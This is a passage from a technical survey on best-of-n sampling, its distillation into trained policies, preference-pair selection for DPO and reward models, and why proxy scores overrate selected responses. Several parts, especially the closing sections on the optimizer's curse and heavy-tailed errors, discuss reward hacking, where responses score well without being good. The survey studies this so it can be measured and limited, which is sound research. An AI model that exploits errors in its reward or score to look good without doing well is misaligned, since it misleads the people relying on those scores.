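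In the earlier example, with four equally likely responses scoring 0, 1, 2 and 3, the best of four draws has probabilities of 0.004, 0.059, 0.254 and 0.684. The divergence is 0.59 nats, slightly below the 0.64 in the table. With 64 draws, the top response is selected almost every time and the divergence approaches its maximum of $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats, while the formula gives 3.17. The win rate $n/(n+1)$ is also an upper bound. In this example, the actual win rate cannot exceed 87.5% if ties count as half a win, because the opponent gives the top response a quarter of the time.

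Beirami and colleagues show that the error in the divergence formula is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the base policy's most likely response. For n equal to 64, this guarantees an error below 0.01 nats if no response has a probability above about one in 800,000. Most long answers easily meet that condition, but short factual answers do not. On prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", they found the formula badly off even at around 20 samples. Published comparisons that rely on the formula therefore overstate how far best-of-n moves from the base policy.

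### Best-of-n is close to the best possible win rate

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked which policy has the highest win rate for a given KL divergence from the base policy. The win rate is simply the average of $u(y)$, so this is the KL-penalised objective from the previous section with the quantile in place of the reward. The solution is therefore exponential in the quantile:

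$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{c\,u(y)},$$

where a larger $c$ allows more divergence. Best-of-n multiplies the base policy by $u^{n-1}$, which equals $e^{(n-1)\log u}$. It puts the logarithm of the quantile where the optimal policy has the quantile itself. Gui and colleagues show that this costs less than one percentage point of win rate. The gap is widest at n equal to 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal policy with the same divergence about 67.6%.

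Thresholds are less efficient than best-of-n by this measure. Suppose developers keep every response above a threshold that the base policy clears a quarter of the time. According to Beirami and colleagues' formulas, the divergence is 1.39 nats and the win rate is 87.5%. Best-of-10 has nearly the same divergence, 1.40 nats, but a win rate of 90.9%. The threshold needs fewer samples, about four for each response kept, so it may still be the better choice when saving samples matters more than limiting divergence.

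A threshold also did badly in *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026), which fine-tuned a model that generates both text and images. The team trained on only the samples that scored at least 0.5, which were 57% of about 357,000. This did worse than reward-weighted regression on every benchmark, and on several it did no better than the original model. The team concludes that the gains come from how training applies the reward, and that filtering alone is not enough. That is fair for this filter, but a single cut-off that keeps more than half the samples is mild selection, and the team did not test training on only the best sample for each prompt.

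The optimality result applies only to a win rate measured with the same scores that picked the winners. If a reward model scored responses at random, the best of four would still win 80% of the time by those scores, and the policy would still move 0.64 nats, but people would prefer the winners only half the time. Gui and colleagues could not have detected this problem in their experiments, because they used the same reward model to rank the samples and judge the results.

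Two later papers analyze best-of-n at inference time in terms of the true reward. Sriraman and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that with a suitable n it is also optimal for win rate under the true reward, provided that the base policy and the reward model are good enough. Their proof relies on the fact that best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it is under the base policy. If the reward model misjudges some share of comparisons on ordinary samples, its error on the winners is therefore at most n times as large. That guarantee is weak at n = 64, and they find that best-of-n remains vulnerable to reward hacking, where responses score well without being good. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, likewise find that its effectiveness depends critically on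 the quality of the proxy score. The true reward can fall at large n, which a later section covers.

### Training one model to match the winners

Answering every user with the best of 64 samples takes 64 times as much generation. Training can do this work in advance, so that a single sample from the new model is about as good as the best of n from the old. Supervised training on the best samples achieves this in principle, since the policy that minimises its loss is exactly $\pi_n$, but in practice it often falls well short. Gui and colleagues drew eight samples per prompt, leaving seven of the eight scored samples unused, and found only marginal improvement over the base policy. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, also found that this method gave a poor trade-off between reward and divergence.

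Distillation methods aim at the same distribution $\pi_n$ and use more of the information in the scores. Amini and colleagues reverse the direction of the KL divergence. Substituting the formula for $\pi_n$ gives, up to a constant,

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_n) = (n-1)\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log u(y)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

This is ordinary KL-penalised reinforcement learning with $\log u$ as the reward and $1/(n-1)$ as the strength of the penalty. Because of the logarithm, the reward drops much further for bad responses than it rises for good ones. Moving from the median to the top adds 0.69, whereas falling from the median to the 1st percentile subtracts 3.9. The training samples now come from the policy as it changes, and each one receives a graded reward instead of being either kept or discarded.

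Amini and colleagues estimate $u$ by sampling responses from the base policy once, before training, and counting how many score lower than the response in question. About 200 samples per prompt gave an almost stable estimate, and as few as 32 gave competitive results. They can then raise n without drawing more samples, because n appears only as a number in the objective.

They tested the method on writing positive film reviews and summarizing Reddit posts. For the reviews, they plotted win rate against KL divergence for many trained models. Half of the models with the best trade-offs came from their method, 42% from DPO and 4% from PPO. They scored the summaries with a larger reward model that wasn't used in training. Their method beat PPO when the models sampled with little randomness and roughly tied with it otherwise. Neither did as well as drawing 100 samples and keeping the best.

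*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) combines both directions of the divergence. Its loss mixes supervised training on the winners with the policy gradient on $\log u$. On a news summarisation task, an equal mix reduced both divergences, while supervised training alone lagged in score quantile.

J-BOND, the practical version of the method, targets the best of only two samples from a slowly updated copy of the policy. Repeating this makes the selection stronger each time, since taking the best of two from a best-of-2 policy is the same as taking the best of four from the original. Two samples are far too few to estimate a response's quantile $u$, so J-BOND replaces $\log u$ with a crude reward of $-\log 16$ if the response scores below both samples and 0 otherwise. A median response loses to both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is $-\tfrac{1}{4}\log 16 = -\log 2$, which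 equals $\log u$ at the median. On the language model Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached higher scores for the same divergence than a standard policy-gradient method did at any of four penalty strengths.

BoNBoN, the method from Gui and colleagues, stays offline and also trains on the worst of the n samples. Under $\pi_n$, the log-probability of the best sample minus that of the worst exceeds the same difference under the base policy by an average of

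$$(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \frac{1}{k},$$

or about 18.1 nats for n equal to 8. A squared-error term trains the model towards that gap, so there is no penalty strength to tune. On its own, this term lets the model lower the probability of both responses as long as the worst falls further, and Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. They therefore add the supervised loss on the winner to hold its probability up. On dialogue and summarisation, DPO and a related method needed responses nearly twice as long to reach comparable win rates.

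With unlimited data and an exact fit, all these methods and plain imitation would produce the same policy. With real data, they differ in how close they get to that policy, and all of them rely on the reward model's ranking, including any errors in it.

### Soft best-of-n

Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, study a rule that joins best-of-n to softmax weighting. Draw $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from the base policy, then pick response $i$ with probability

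$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{r(x,y_j)/\beta}}.$$

As the temperature $\beta$ falls towards zero with n fixed, the rule becomes best-of-n. As the temperature rises, the choice among the n becomes uniform and the rule returns the base policy. If the temperature stays fixed and n grows, the distribution of the picks, $\pi_{n,\beta}$, approaches the exponentially tilted distribution $\pi^*$ from the previous section. Verdun and colleagues prove that

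$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{n,\beta}) \leq \log\left(1 + \frac{C^2}{n}\right),$$

where $C$ is the standard deviation of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the base policy divided by its mean. The divergence therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and they show that no faster rate holds in general.

The constant depends heavily on the temperature. For scores between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees a divergence below 0.01 nats with about 140 samples at temperature 0.5, but requires about 550,000 at temperature 0.1. At low temperatures $\pi^*$ puts nearly all its probability on the top response, and the rule can pick that response only if it is among the n samples.

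Picking one response with softmax probabilities and training on it gives, on average, the same gradient as training on all n responses with softmax weights. Normalising the weights over a few samples therefore trains the model towards $\pi_{n,\beta}$, not $\pi^*$. In the worked example at temperature 0.5, $\pi^*$ gives the top response a probability of 86%. Four random draws miss that response 32% of the time, so a model trained on softmax-weighted groups of four will give it at most 68%. Like best-of-n, the weighted scheme cannot make any response more than n times as likely as it was before training.

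Best-of-n sampling can resemble sampling from a tilted distribution. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the two become equivalent for long responses if n grows exponentially with length. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) gives an approximation for ordinary n, also under strong assumptions, in which the matching temperature falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{2\log n}$. When the scores have a standard deviation of 1, its formula gives a temperature of about 0.62 for 16 samples and 0.45 for 64, so quadrupling the number of samples sharpens the selection only modestly.

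Best-of-n can match the tilted distribution poorly when there are few possible responses. Verdun and colleagues give an example with three, where the best has a probability of 5% and a far higher score than the others. Best-of-n has a clearly lower expected reward than the tilted distribution with the same KL divergence until n reaches about 50. Soft best-of-n comes close to the tilted distribution at smaller n if the temperature is not too low. Gui and colleagues measured win rate instead, and assumed that every response is improbable. Their result is compatible with this example because a policy can win nearly as often as possible and still miss the few responses that would raise the average reward most.

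### What happens when the scores are rescaled

Best-of-n selects the same sample after any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, such as doubling them or taking logarithms. Softmax weights depend on the scale of the scores, so a team that switches to a new reward model can keep the same n but must retune the temperature.

*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) shows that a broad family of filters, including best-of-n, maximises a reshaped reward minus a KL penalty. For best-of-n, the reshaped reward is $\log u$, whatever the scale of the original reward. Keeping more of the samples weakens the tilt. If developers keep the top two of four samples instead of only the best, the very best responses become twice as likely rather than four times as likely.

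Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the samples, so it ignores how much better the top one is. Scores of 0.71 and 0.70 lead to the same choice as scores of 0.9 and 0.1, even though a gap of 0.01 may be well within the reward model's error. Softmax weighting at temperature 0.1 would give the first pair nearly equal weights and the second pair a ratio of about 3,000 to 1. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that relying on ranks makes training more robust to reward hacking. It does stop one extremely high score from dominating a batch, but best-of-n still selects a bad response if the reward model wrongly ranks it first, however small its lead.

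## Choosing preference pairs from scored samples

DPO and reward models train on pairs, so a developer who has scored n responses to a prompt must pick a loser as well as a winner. Best-versus-worst selection pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, while best-versus-random selection pairs it with a random one of the others. The pair in the introduction, with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, is a best-versus-worst pair. Best-versus-random selection could also have paired the 0.9 response with the one that scored 0.4 or 0.7. With only two responses, both rules select the same pair.

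Best-versus-worst pairing is common today. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers sampled four responses per prompt, scored them with a larger model and paired the best with the worst. They dropped any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to stop DPO from learning a preference for length.

Selecting responses by a score can yield good winners but poor preference pairs. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) compares DPO runs that used the same base model, critic, pool of responses and budget of 4,000 pairs, and differed only in the rule that turned the critic's scores into pairs. The policy trained on pairs from a pass-or-fail gate met its target on 31% of samples, compared with 13% for the policy trained on pairs from a simple sum of scores.

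### Why the worst response makes a reliable loser

The main argument for best-versus-worst pairs is that the scoring model is more likely to order them correctly. Suppose true quality is normally distributed, and the scoring errors are independent and normal with the same variance. With two samples, the scores put the pair in the wrong order 25% of the time. Best-versus-worst pairs are misordered about 11% of the time with four samples and about 0.1% with 64. Best-versus-random pairs from 64 samples are misordered about 9% of the time, because the random loser is sometimes nearly as good as the winner.

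*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) used such pairs to improve a reward model. They trained a first model on half of a set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. That model then picked the best and worst of 64 new summaries for each post, and they trained a second model on an equal mix of human and synthetic pairs. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with held-out human comparisons. It also shows how often a separately trained judge rated the summary that each reward model selected from 64 at inference time above a single summary.

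| Training data for the reward model | Agreement with people | Win rate of its best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| With pairs from two samples | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| With best-versus-random pairs | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| With best-versus-worst pairs | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Pace and colleagues also prove that if the first model's preference probabilities are never off by more than $\epsilon$, best-versus-worst pairs are correct with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon$ as n grows. That assumption rules out large errors on unusual responses, the kind of responses that turn up when n is large. They looked for a decline in performance at large n and saw none up to n = 64.

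### What a reward model learns from the pairs

The pairs determine the scale of the learned reward as well as the ranking. Suppose that the chosen response comes from a distribution $p_+$ and the rejected one, independently, from $p_-$. Responses $a$ and $b$ can then meet in two ways, with $a$ chosen or with $b$ chosen. Among the pairs that contain both, the share with $a$ chosen is

$$\frac{p_+(a)\,p_-(b)}{p_+(a)\,p_-(b) + p_+(b)\,p_-(a)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_+(a)}{p_-(a)} - \log\frac{p_+(b)}{p_-(b)}\right).$$

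This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $\log(p_+/p_-)$ as the score. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley–Terry training recovers this log ratio, up to a constant for each prompt, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), they apply the result to scored samples. Selection multiplies the base policy by $n u^{n-1}$ for the best of n, where $u$ is the score quantile, and by $n(1-u)^{n-1}$ for the worst. When every response is individually improbable, the learned rewards are therefore

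$$r_{\text{random}} = (n-1)\log u, \qquad r_{\text{worst}} = (n-1)\log\frac{u}{1-u},$$

where the loser is an independent random response in the first case and the worst of a separate set of n in the second.

| Score quantile | Random loser, n = 2 | Random loser, n = 16 | Worst-of-n loser, n = 2 | Worst-of-n loser, n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −2.30 | −34.5 | −2.20 | −33.0 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −10.4 | 0 | 0 |
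| 0.90 | −0.11 | −1.6 | 2.20 | 33.0 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.2 | 4.60 | 68.9 |

Whether the loser is random or the worst of n, the reward rises with the quantile, so it preserves the judge's ranking. Going from 2 samples to 16 multiplies every gap in reward by 15. With a random loser, the model mostly learns which responses are bad. At n = 2, the gap between the 10th percentile and the median is 1.6, but the gap between the 90th and 99th percentiles is only 0.1. With a worst-of-n loser, those gaps are 2.2 and 2.4.

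For DPO, setting the policy's implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ equal to the first expression gives a policy proportional to $\pi_0\, u^{(n-1)/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, this is the best-of-n distribution. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, pairs chosen from four samples give the best-of-31 distribution. The second expression is much steeper near the highest scores. At $\beta = 0.1$, even with n = 2, the ideal policy puts almost all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. Developers usually stop DPO after one or a few passes through the data, well before the policy reaches these limits.

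In practice, pipelines take the winner and loser from the same pool of responses, so the winner always has the higher score. The model can then keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between the scores it assigns to each pair, and only limits on the model or on training time keep those scores finite. If the loser is drawn independently, it sometimes outscores the winner, and these reversed pairs stop the gaps from growing indefinitely. A fresh random response outscores the best of n a third of the time at n = 2 and 6% of the time at n = 16. The worst of a separate set of n outscores it one time in six at n = 2 and about once in 600 million at n = 16.

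As n grows, backward pairs disappear and the two ways of drawing losers produce nearly the same data. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, for reward models with bounded scores, the mean squared difference between the learned gaps is at most proportional to $1/(n-1)$ for best-versus-random pairs and shrinks exponentially for best-versus-worst pairs.

### How many candidates to draw

Larger gaps, which Pukdee and colleagues call margins, make a ranking easier to learn because a moderate estimation error is less likely to reverse it. But a large n narrows the range of comparisons. With two samples, a quarter of the pairs compare two responses from the middle half of the base policy's range. With 16 samples, that share falls to about 0.6% for best-versus-random pairs and one in 65,536 for best-versus-worst pairs.

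They measure this loss with connectivity, which compares, in the worst case, how strongly the training pairs and the test pairs distinguish between two candidate reward functions. If connectivity is low, two reward functions can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs. Margins grow in proportion to n. The theorems allow connectivity to fall exponentially with n but do not prove that it does, because their upper bounds do not shrink to zero. Connectivity did fall as n rose in their experiments.

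On synthetic data with 16 possible responses, a large n gave higher accuracy with few training pairs. From 8,192 pairs upwards, n = 2 did as well or better, and with 131,072 pairs it beat n = 8 by up to 10 points. In a more realistic test, a reward model was trained on answers sampled from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reproduce the rankings of an existing reward model. With few pairs, a large n again helped, and best-versus-worst beat best-versus-random. With more pairs the differences faded, but a small n never overtook a large one.

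Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large n when preference labels are scarce, and a small n with more pairs when labels are easy to get. In their Llama experiment, 2,048 pairs at n = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at n = 2, but the n = 2 setup needed half as many generated responses.

The advice for scarce labels depends on how people pick the best response. A knockout tournament among $n$ responses takes $n-1$ comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues give the number of comparisons as $\log_2 n$, but that is the number of rounds. At $n-1$ comparisons per pair, the 2,048 pairs at n = 16 require 30,720 human comparisons, and the 8,192 pairs at n = 2 require 8,192. A large n saves human effort only if people can pick the best of many responses at a glance, as they perhaps can with images.

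Developers can also change which responses the base policy produces. The margin between two responses grows with the probability that the base policy gives to responses ranked between them. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses to the pool improved accuracy, and adding high-scoring ones reduced it. Adding high-scoring answers also reduced accuracy on school maths problems, probably because the hard distinction there is between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one.

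This theory assumes that the judge correctly identifies the best response. The experiments mostly keep that assumption, since the Llama experiment used the same reward model to label the training and test pairs. If the judge makes mistakes, $u$ is the quantile of the proxy score, and a larger n increases the margins of mislabeled pairs as well as correctly labeled ones.

### When the lowest score makes a poor loser

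In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that best-versus-worst pairs can become less effective for DPO as n grows. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs selected by a reward model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions on which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

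They then drew 200 samples per prompt and picked seven: the highest- and lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They paired these in all 21 possible ways and, for each of four models, trained a separate DPO policy on each kind of pair. The table shows length-adjusted win rates for four of the 21 pairs. The winner is named first, and SD means standard deviations from the mean.

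| Model | Highest, lowest | Highest, −2 SD | +2 SD, lowest | +2 SD, −2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 16.8% | 19.1% | 14.8% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 43.1% | 48.1% | 42.6% | 48.2% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 15.9% | 19.6% | 15.3% | 18.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 33.5% | 34.2% | 30.9% | 32.6% |

Replacing the lowest-scoring loser with one at −2 SD helped all four models, by between 0.7 and 5.0 points. Replacing the highest-scoring winner did not help consistently. With a loser at −2 SD, it barely changed the Llama results and lowered the Mistral models' scores by about 1.5 points each. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so small differences may be noise.

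Xiao and colleagues call a loser at −2 SD crucial, but an average response worked almost as well for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (47.8% win rate), though not for Mistral-7B-Instruct (26.8%). The harm seems to come from using the few lowest-scoring responses in the pool as losers. Among 200 normally distributed scores, only about five fall below −2 SD, and the lowest is typically near −2.7. When they targeted losers at −3 or −4 SD, they would often have got the lowest-scoring response, and the win rates were close to those for the lowest (44.1% and 43.6%).

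They explain the decline as overfitting. As n grows, the gap between the highest and lowest scores widens roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. They argue that this saturates the DPO loss and leaves little to learn from. But the DPO loss depends on the policy's implicit reward, not the reward model's score. At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference, the implicit reward gap is zero for every pair, however far apart the scores are. The loss saturates early only if the pairs are easy for the policy to tell apart.

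In a comparison of six kinds of preference pair, those that matched the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one reached the lowest training loss, which suggests that they were the easiest to learn. If the worst of 200 sampled responses is usually broken in some obvious way, the policy can quickly learn to avoid it without learning what separates a good answer from an ordinary one.

Another possibility is that the extreme scores are wrong. If the top responses were badly overrated, replacing them with responses at +2 SD should have helped, but in most cases it did not. With 400 samples, the replacement improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 1.6 points when the rejected response was at −2 SD, but made it 2.7 points worse when the rejected response was the lowest-scoring one.

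Scoring errors among the lowest-scored responses explain the win rates better, since a rejected response that was scored too low teaches the policy to avoid a good answer. If these errors were random, the pairs would be harder to fit, which the loss curves contradict. A consistent error, such as marking down a particular style, would be easy to fit. The overfitting account therefore has more support, once it is corrected to refer to what is easy for the policy to fit, but the experiments do not rule out consistent errors. Having people or a second reward model rescore the lowest responses could settle the question.

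Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the best of all n samples as the winner and the worst of only five as the loser. The worst of five lies on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. With this rule, the win rate generally rose as n increased from 5 to 200, and the pattern was similar with a second reward model.

In *West-of-N*, Pace and colleagues found that reward models kept improving up to 64 samples, whereas DPO had declined by 60 in Xiao's main example. Half of the training pairs in *West-of-N* were human comparisons, which may have supplied the comparisons between middling responses that best-versus-worst pairs lack.

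### Whether to prefer large or small gaps

Filtering an existing set of preference pairs can improve training. Lin et al. found that keeping pairs with a large reward gap improved both reward models and DPO (*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*). *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) used validation loss to rank pairs by difficulty, and found that removing the difficult ones improved DPO on four models and two datasets. Training on the remaining pairs in order of difficulty worked about as well as shuffling them, so the gain came from removing the difficult pairs.

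*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps and reported better results than other selection methods. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) found that training on the hardest 10% of reasoning problems improved performance by up to 47%, compared with 3% to 15% for easy problems.

These papers measure different things. Lin et al. use the reward gap, the 2025 paper on small gaps uses the policy's implicit reward, and *Hard Examples Are All You Need* uses how often the base model fails a problem. That last study trained with GRPO, which learns nothing from a problem when every sampled answer gets the same score, so easy problems were bound to contribute little. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues point out that the reward model's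 gap and the policy's implicit gap often give contradictory ratings of the same pair. A pair can have a large reward gap and a small implicit gap if the policy has not yet learned the difference.

Wrong labels could also explain why small-gap pairs do badly. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* found that difficult pairs did more harm in a dataset known to contain mislabelled examples. Pace and colleagues improved their synthetic data by keeping only pairs that the first reward model was confident about. Earlier work had found that the same kind of filter hurt when people supplied the labels, and Pace and colleagues suggest that close comparisons may still be informative when a person judges them.

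Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues (*Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, ICLR 2026) assumed access to a perfect reward model to rule out wrong labels. They defined difficulty by the reward gap, with larger gaps meaning easier pairs, and tested reward-model training, DPO and GRPO. Easier pairs consistently gave better results, especially with smaller base models, and the 20% of pairs with the largest gaps often matched or beat the full dataset. Wrong labels therefore cannot be the whole reason small-gap pairs do worse. Easier pairs kept their advantage with noise added to the rewards.

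This result favours large gaps, but not the largest possible. In Xiao's experiments, the smallest gaps did badly (34.6% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a winner at +2 SD and a loser at +1), but the largest gap was not the best. Pukdee and colleagues found something similar when they varied the quality of the rejected responses in synthetic data. Very bad and very good losers both lowered connectivity, and low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy.

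Small-gap pairs may still be useful with a different loss. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) applies DPO to the easier pairs and ordinary supervised training on the chosen response to the harder ones. If both responses are good, the model benefits from imitating one but not from making the other less likely.

*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) combines the two kinds of gap. For each prompt, it selects the pair with the largest value of

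$$\sigma(-\hat z)\,\Delta q,$$

where $\Delta q$ is the gap in the scores and $\hat z$ is an estimate of the policy's implicit gap. A pair with a score gap of 2 that the policy already ranks correctly by a margin of 3 gets a value of 0.09. A pair with a score gap of 1 that the policy ranks the wrong way round by 0.5 gets 0.62, so the method prefers it. This avoids spending training on differences that the policy already knows. But a pair on which the scores and the policy disagree may also be one that the scoring model got wrong, so the rule depends on accurate scores.

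Elaborate selection may not be worth the effort when the data come from the current policy. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares ways of choosing pairs for online DPO, in which the policy generates new candidates throughout training. Active selection had trouble beating random choice when the prompts, labelling budget and amount of training were held fixed.

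## Why selected examples are overrated, and when true quality falls

A reward model whose scores are right on average can still overrate the responses selected for their high scores. A response may score highest because it is good or because an error raised its score, and selecting by score does not separate the two cases. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for managers who choose the option with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed on average. The same argument applies to choosing the response with the highest proxy score from n samples.

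### The optimizer's curse

Write $r_i$ for the true reward of response $i$ and $s_i$ for its proxy score. Suppose that the scores are unbiased, so the error $s_i - r_i$ averages zero for every response. Let $w$ be the response with the highest score and $b$ the response with the highest true reward. Then

$$s_w - r_w \;\geq\; s_w - r_b \;\geq\; s_b - r_b.$$

The first inequality holds because no response is truly better than $b$, and the second because no response scores higher than $w$. The right-hand side averages zero, so the winner's overestimation averages at least zero. This average is positive if errors sometimes put another response ahead of $b$.

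This short proof comes from Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), which also reproduces Smith and Winkler's numerical examples. If all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the winner is overestimated by an average of 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

Overestimation is greatest when the options are equally good, and it shrinks slowly as they move apart. For three options spaced one standard deviation of error apart, Smith and Winkler first reported an overestimation of only 0.22, but a simulation error led them to raise it to 0.54 in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007). At a spacing of two standard deviations, choosing the highest score finds the best option 92% of the time but still overestimates the winner by 0.21. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic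 and Fithian, 2024) also notes that the bias is greatest when many candidates compete closely, as samples from one policy for one prompt often do.

An error that is the same for every response to a prompt does no harm, because it leaves their ranking unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that such an error therefore cannot make the true reward of best-of-n fall as n grows.

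Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a paper on business experiments, separate the winner's overestimation from the regret, which is the true reward lost by not picking the best option. The two are linked by

$$\underbrace{s_w - r_w}_{\text{overestimation}} = (s_w - r_b) + \underbrace{(r_b - r_w)}_{\text{regret}}.$$

Regret depends only on which response is selected, so it is the relevant measure for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, whose loss ignores the score. Overestimation matters when developers use the score itself, for example with a fixed threshold, which becomes easier to clear by luck as n grows. Overestimation also matters when a critic learns from its own highest estimates, because the inflated scores become training targets.

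### A worked example with normal errors

Suppose the true rewards of the responses to a prompt are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent normal error with the same mean and standard deviation. The reward model's scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the top score among 16 responses averages 1.41 × 1.77, or about 2.5.

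To find what the winner is really worth, write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the true reward and $\tau^2$ for the variance of the error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that when both have mean zero,

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid s] = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}\, s.$$

Here the fraction is one half, so the highest-scoring of 16 examples has a true quality of about 1.25, and its score overestimates that quality by about 1.25.

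| n | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true reward | True reward of the best response in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.83 |

The overestimation grows with n, but so does the true reward, because a higher score always implies a higher expected true reward. Larger errors slow this gain but never reverse it. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3, the best of 16 samples would have an expected true reward of 0.56, and reaching 1.25 would take about 15,000 samples.

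Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking each estimate towards what one expected beforehand. In this example, that means halving every score. The halved scores are right on average, even for the winner, but the ranking stays the same, so best-of-n selects the same training data. Shrinkage changes the ranking only if the developer knows some scores are less reliable than others, which is the idea behind pessimism.

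### Overestimation under softmax weighting

Softmax weighting multiplies the density of each response by $e^{s/\beta}$. Since $s$ is the true reward $r$ plus an error $e$, this factor splits into $e^{r/\beta}$ and $e^{e/\beta}$. Multiplying a normal density with variance $\sigma^2$ by $e^{r/\beta}$ shifts its mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves its variance alone. Under the ideal softmax policy, therefore,

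$$\text{true reward} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta}, \qquad \text{overestimation} = \frac{\tau^2}{\beta}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

When both standard deviations are 1, temperature 1 gives a true reward of 1, an overestimation of 1 and a divergence of 1 nat. At temperature 0.5, the true reward and the overestimation are both 2, and the divergence is 4 nats. As with best-of-n, half of the apparent gain is real. At a divergence of 1.84 nats, the same as for best-of-16, the softmax policy has a true reward of about 1.35, slightly more than best-of-16's 1.25.

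These formulas describe the ideal target. Softmax weighting over 16 samples cannot favour high scores more than best-of-16 does, so the average overestimation stays below 1.25 at any temperature.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the ideal target may not exist. Its normaliser $Z(x)$, the average of $e^{s/\beta}$ under the base policy, is then infinite at every temperature.

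Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when proxy scores are heavy-tailed under the base policy, another policy can reach any expected proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. Suppose that a response scores above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, so that one in a trillion scores above 10,000. A policy that gives such responses a probability of 0.001, and otherwise copies the base policy, raises the expected score by more than 10 with a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. If the extreme scores are errors, the true reward barely changes, and the KL penalty has not prevented reward hacking.

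Kwa and colleagues find the same division for filtering. As the cut-off rises, the average true reward of the selected responses approaches the base policy's average when independent errors are heavy-tailed, but keeps rising when their tails are sufficiently light. In practice, softmax weights are always well defined because the set of samples is finite, but one response with an extreme score can receive nearly all the weight.

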